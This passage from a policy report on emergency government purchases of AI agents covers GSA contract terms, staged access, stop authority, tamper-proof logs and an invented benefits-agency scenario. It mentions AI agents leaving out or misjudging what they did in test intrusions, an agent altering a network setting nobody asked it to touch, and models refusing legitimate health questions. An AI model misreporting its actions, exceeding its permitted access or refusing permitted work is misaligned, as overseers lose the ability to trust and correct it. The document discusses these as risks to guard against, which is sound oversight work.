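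GSA also removed most of the clause's requirements for "unbiased AI principles", which many commenters considered unworkable. Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* that Jessica Tillipman greeted the change with "Hallelujah". But the government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content", a term that Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found alarmingly vague. An official could use a vague term to punish a supplier, and agencies might then lose a product for reasons unrelated to its quality.

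Under the June draft, a model could not refuse a request because of its supplier's own discretionary policies (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*). This would help a health agency if the model kept refusing its legitimate questions about a disease. It could also remove a safeguard against misuse in a crisis, when officials may have relaxed their own rules.

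It is too early to know whether suppliers will comply with the clause or whether officials will enforce it. The clause is part of GSA's own buying rules, so an agency that signs its own emergency contract may have to add similar terms itself, as may the Defense Department in its prototype agreements.

### Access in stages

An agency can expand an AI agent's access in stages instead of granting full access on the first day. At first, the agent can read copies of files and report what it finds. If that goes well, it can draft changes for staff to make themselves. In the third stage, it makes changes, but only after a person approves each one.

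Staged access limits the damage from faults that short tests miss. The University of Minnesota's health system, which tested the Epic index separately from Michigan's hospitals, effectively used the first stage when it hid the scores from doctors and nurses. This is good evidence that a prediction tool can be tried out safely this way. However, an agent that reads well may still make careless changes, so the agency has to test it again at each stage. Reading can start almost at once, but each later stage might take a week or more to reach.

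Approval also protects people only if the person approving has time to check each change. If an agent proposes 200 changes a day and each takes 15 minutes to check, the agency needs 50 hours of checking a day, or about seven people. An agency with three reviewers would have to slow the agent down or let its staff approve changes they had not read.

Someone must also be able to stop the agent. The GSA clause gives the government the legal right to do so, but an agency needs a named official who can cut off the agent's access at any hour, and a deputy for when that person is unavailable. Naming them takes minutes, but officials in a hurry can neglect to do it. HSToday reports that Coast Guard officials said one urgent contract left too little time to appoint the person who would normally oversee the contractor, so they relied on staff at the site. HealthCare.gov also suffered from a lack of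 clear leadership.

Stopping the agent is much easier if the agency has a fallback, such as another supplier's model or staff who can do the work by hand. The health department's switch from Claude to other assistants shows that a fallback can work for ordinary office tasks. An agent connected to live systems would be harder to replace. Vaintrob therefore suggests crisis plans in which qualified staff can take over from a failed system. Each test of such a plan takes about a day, and an agency can't use the plan if it has cut those staff.

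An agency using AI agents should have staff report any unexpected action to the named official within a day, even if it did no harm. These reports help the official decide when to stop, and sending them to one person avoids scattering warnings as HealthCare.gov's managers did. The agency also needs logs the agent can't alter, because an agent can misjudge or leave out what it did, as the intrusions during Anthropic's tests showed. Reporting takes a few minutes per incident and doesn't delay the start.

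Finally, someone outside the project should review the purchase before the contract ends and ask whether the agency would choose the product today, knowing its full price and faults. If the need continues, the agency should hold a new competition. The existing supplier must not help prepare it, or that supplier may end up as the only bidder, as GC Strategies did in Canada.

### Which safeguards to keep when time is short

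Vaintrob warns that agencies will drop overly burdensome safeguards, particularly in a crisis. Clumsy safeguards may even increase the danger, because they use up staff time and make a system look safer than it is. She recommends focusing on strong safeguards that are easy to apply. One way to choose them is to rank safeguards by how much harm each would prevent per day of delay it would cause.

Suppose every day without AI agents costs an agency $1 million in continuing damage (all figures here are invented). A two-day test on the agency's own cases would prevent an average of $6 million in harm, or $3 million per day of delay, so the test is worth doing first. Another 40 days of testing would prevent a further $8 million, or only $200,000 per day. The agency should start using the agents after two days, limit their access, and run the longer tests at the same time.

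The table ranks the main safeguards by how much protection they give per day of delay, from most to least. The delays are rough estimates for an agency that has signed no contract in advance.

| Safeguard | Delay before first use | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Named official who can stop the agents | Under an hour | Indirect, from failed projects |
| Read-only access at first | A few hours | Indirect, from hospital tools |
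| Logs the agents can't change | Half a day | Indirect, from AI test incidents |
| Short test on the agency's own cases | 1 to 2 days | Strong, from several technologies |
| End date and a priced extension | Up to a day | Mixed, because officials often ignored the 150-day limit |
| Standard terms on exit and model changes | 1 to 3 days | Mixed for exit terms, little yet for model changes |
| Full security and safety evaluation | Weeks or months | Good, if reviewers can stop the product |
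| Full competition | Two months or more | Good, but depends on real rivals |

The evaluation and the competition are at the bottom of the table because they take so long, but the agency still needs both and can begin them once the agents are in use. The table omits publication, incident reports and the final review because they don't delay first use. It also omits training and rehearsals because they happen before the crisis, although they take staff away from other work in quiet years.

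The ranking has two weaknesses. Nobody can estimate precisely how much harm a test would prevent, so an official who wants to skip one can always choose a low figure. An average also hides rare disasters. If an AI agent could erase the agency's only backup, the loss might be permanent, and saving a day would not justify the risk. A few limits should therefore apply however urgent the need is.

### An invented emergency purchase

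Suppose attackers break into a benefits agency through a flaw in its payment software. The agency has 600 programs, many written by the same team, and fears that others contain similar flaws. Its engineers would need a year to check them all, so it decides to buy AI agents to help. This example and its figures are invented.

The agency has prepared fairly well. It has contracts with two suppliers, awarded by competition the year before, and both suppliers' models have security authorisation on its existing cloud. Its engineers have also kept a set of 20 old flaws, with copies of the programs that contained them.

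**By day 3**, the agency needs to define the agents' job clearly and set firm limits on what they can do. Officials write a one-page statement of need, requesting a list of likely flaws and explaining how staff will check it. Engineers then run both suppliers' agents on the 20 old flaws. The first supplier's agents find 17 and raise nine false alarms, while the second's find 15 and raise 30. The agency orders from the first supplier and keeps the second as a fallback.

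The order has a spending cap and ends on day 150, with one possible extension of up to 100 days at the same token prices. The agents read copies of the programs on a network that engineers have confirmed is cut off from the internet, and the agents' logs go to a separate system. The head of operations and a deputy can each switch the agents off.

These steps take three days, and attackers might strike again in that time, so the engineers repair the payment software and watch the network in the meantime. If the agency skipped the comparison, it could start perhaps a day sooner, but it might choose the second supplier, whose agents miss more flaws and would give the engineers over three times as many false alarms to check.

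**By day 30**, the agents have moved through the next two stages. In the second week, they draft repairs, which engineers test and install. In the fourth week, after another round of tests, the agents begin installing repairs themselves on less important systems, with an engineer's approval each time. The agents can draft 120 repairs a day, but the agency's four engineers can check only 112 if each works seven hours and spends 15 minutes per repair. The agents put the most dangerous flaws first and leave any repairs the engineers can't get to for the next day.

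On day 24 an agent changes a network setting that nobody asked it to touch. An engineer notices and reports it within the hour, and the deputy stops all the agents. Staff use the logs to find and reverse the change, then remove the agents' access to network settings before restarting them. The interruption lasts six hours. Without logs, the engineers might have had to search every system the agents could reach.

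By day 30, the agency has also published the contract, leaving out the names of the vulnerable programs. It has spent one day working with the second supplier's agents to check that the fallback still works. A full security evaluation is under way, and a small team with nobody from the first supplier has started planning the next competition.

**By day 150**, the agency must be able to stop using the first supplier. Its team publishes the new requirements on day 60, and suppliers have until day 90 to bid. Engineers spend the next 25 days testing the bidders' agents on old flaws, including some found since the attack. They choose a winner on day 115, which leaves 35 days to switch if a new supplier wins.

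A losing bidder could challenge the award, and the challenge might take 100 days. The changeover would then finish on day 250, the last day the extension could cover. The agency fixed the price at the start, so the first supplier can't use the delay to charge more. An official outside the project must still approve the extension in writing and publish the reason, or the agents' access keys will expire.

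Before the award, an independent reviewer compares the flaws the agents found with those engineers found by hand, and counts how many repairs broke something. If the reviewer finds that the agents have finished the urgent work and the agency can manage without them, the agency can cancel the competition and let the contract end.

An agency that had not prepared would have to start more cautiously. It would probably make a direct award, and the security authorisation alone could take longer than the emergency. Within the first few days, the agency could still let agents read copies of programs that contained no personal data, using isolated computers. It should wait to connect them to live systems until it had a working fallback and enough engineers to check the agents' work.
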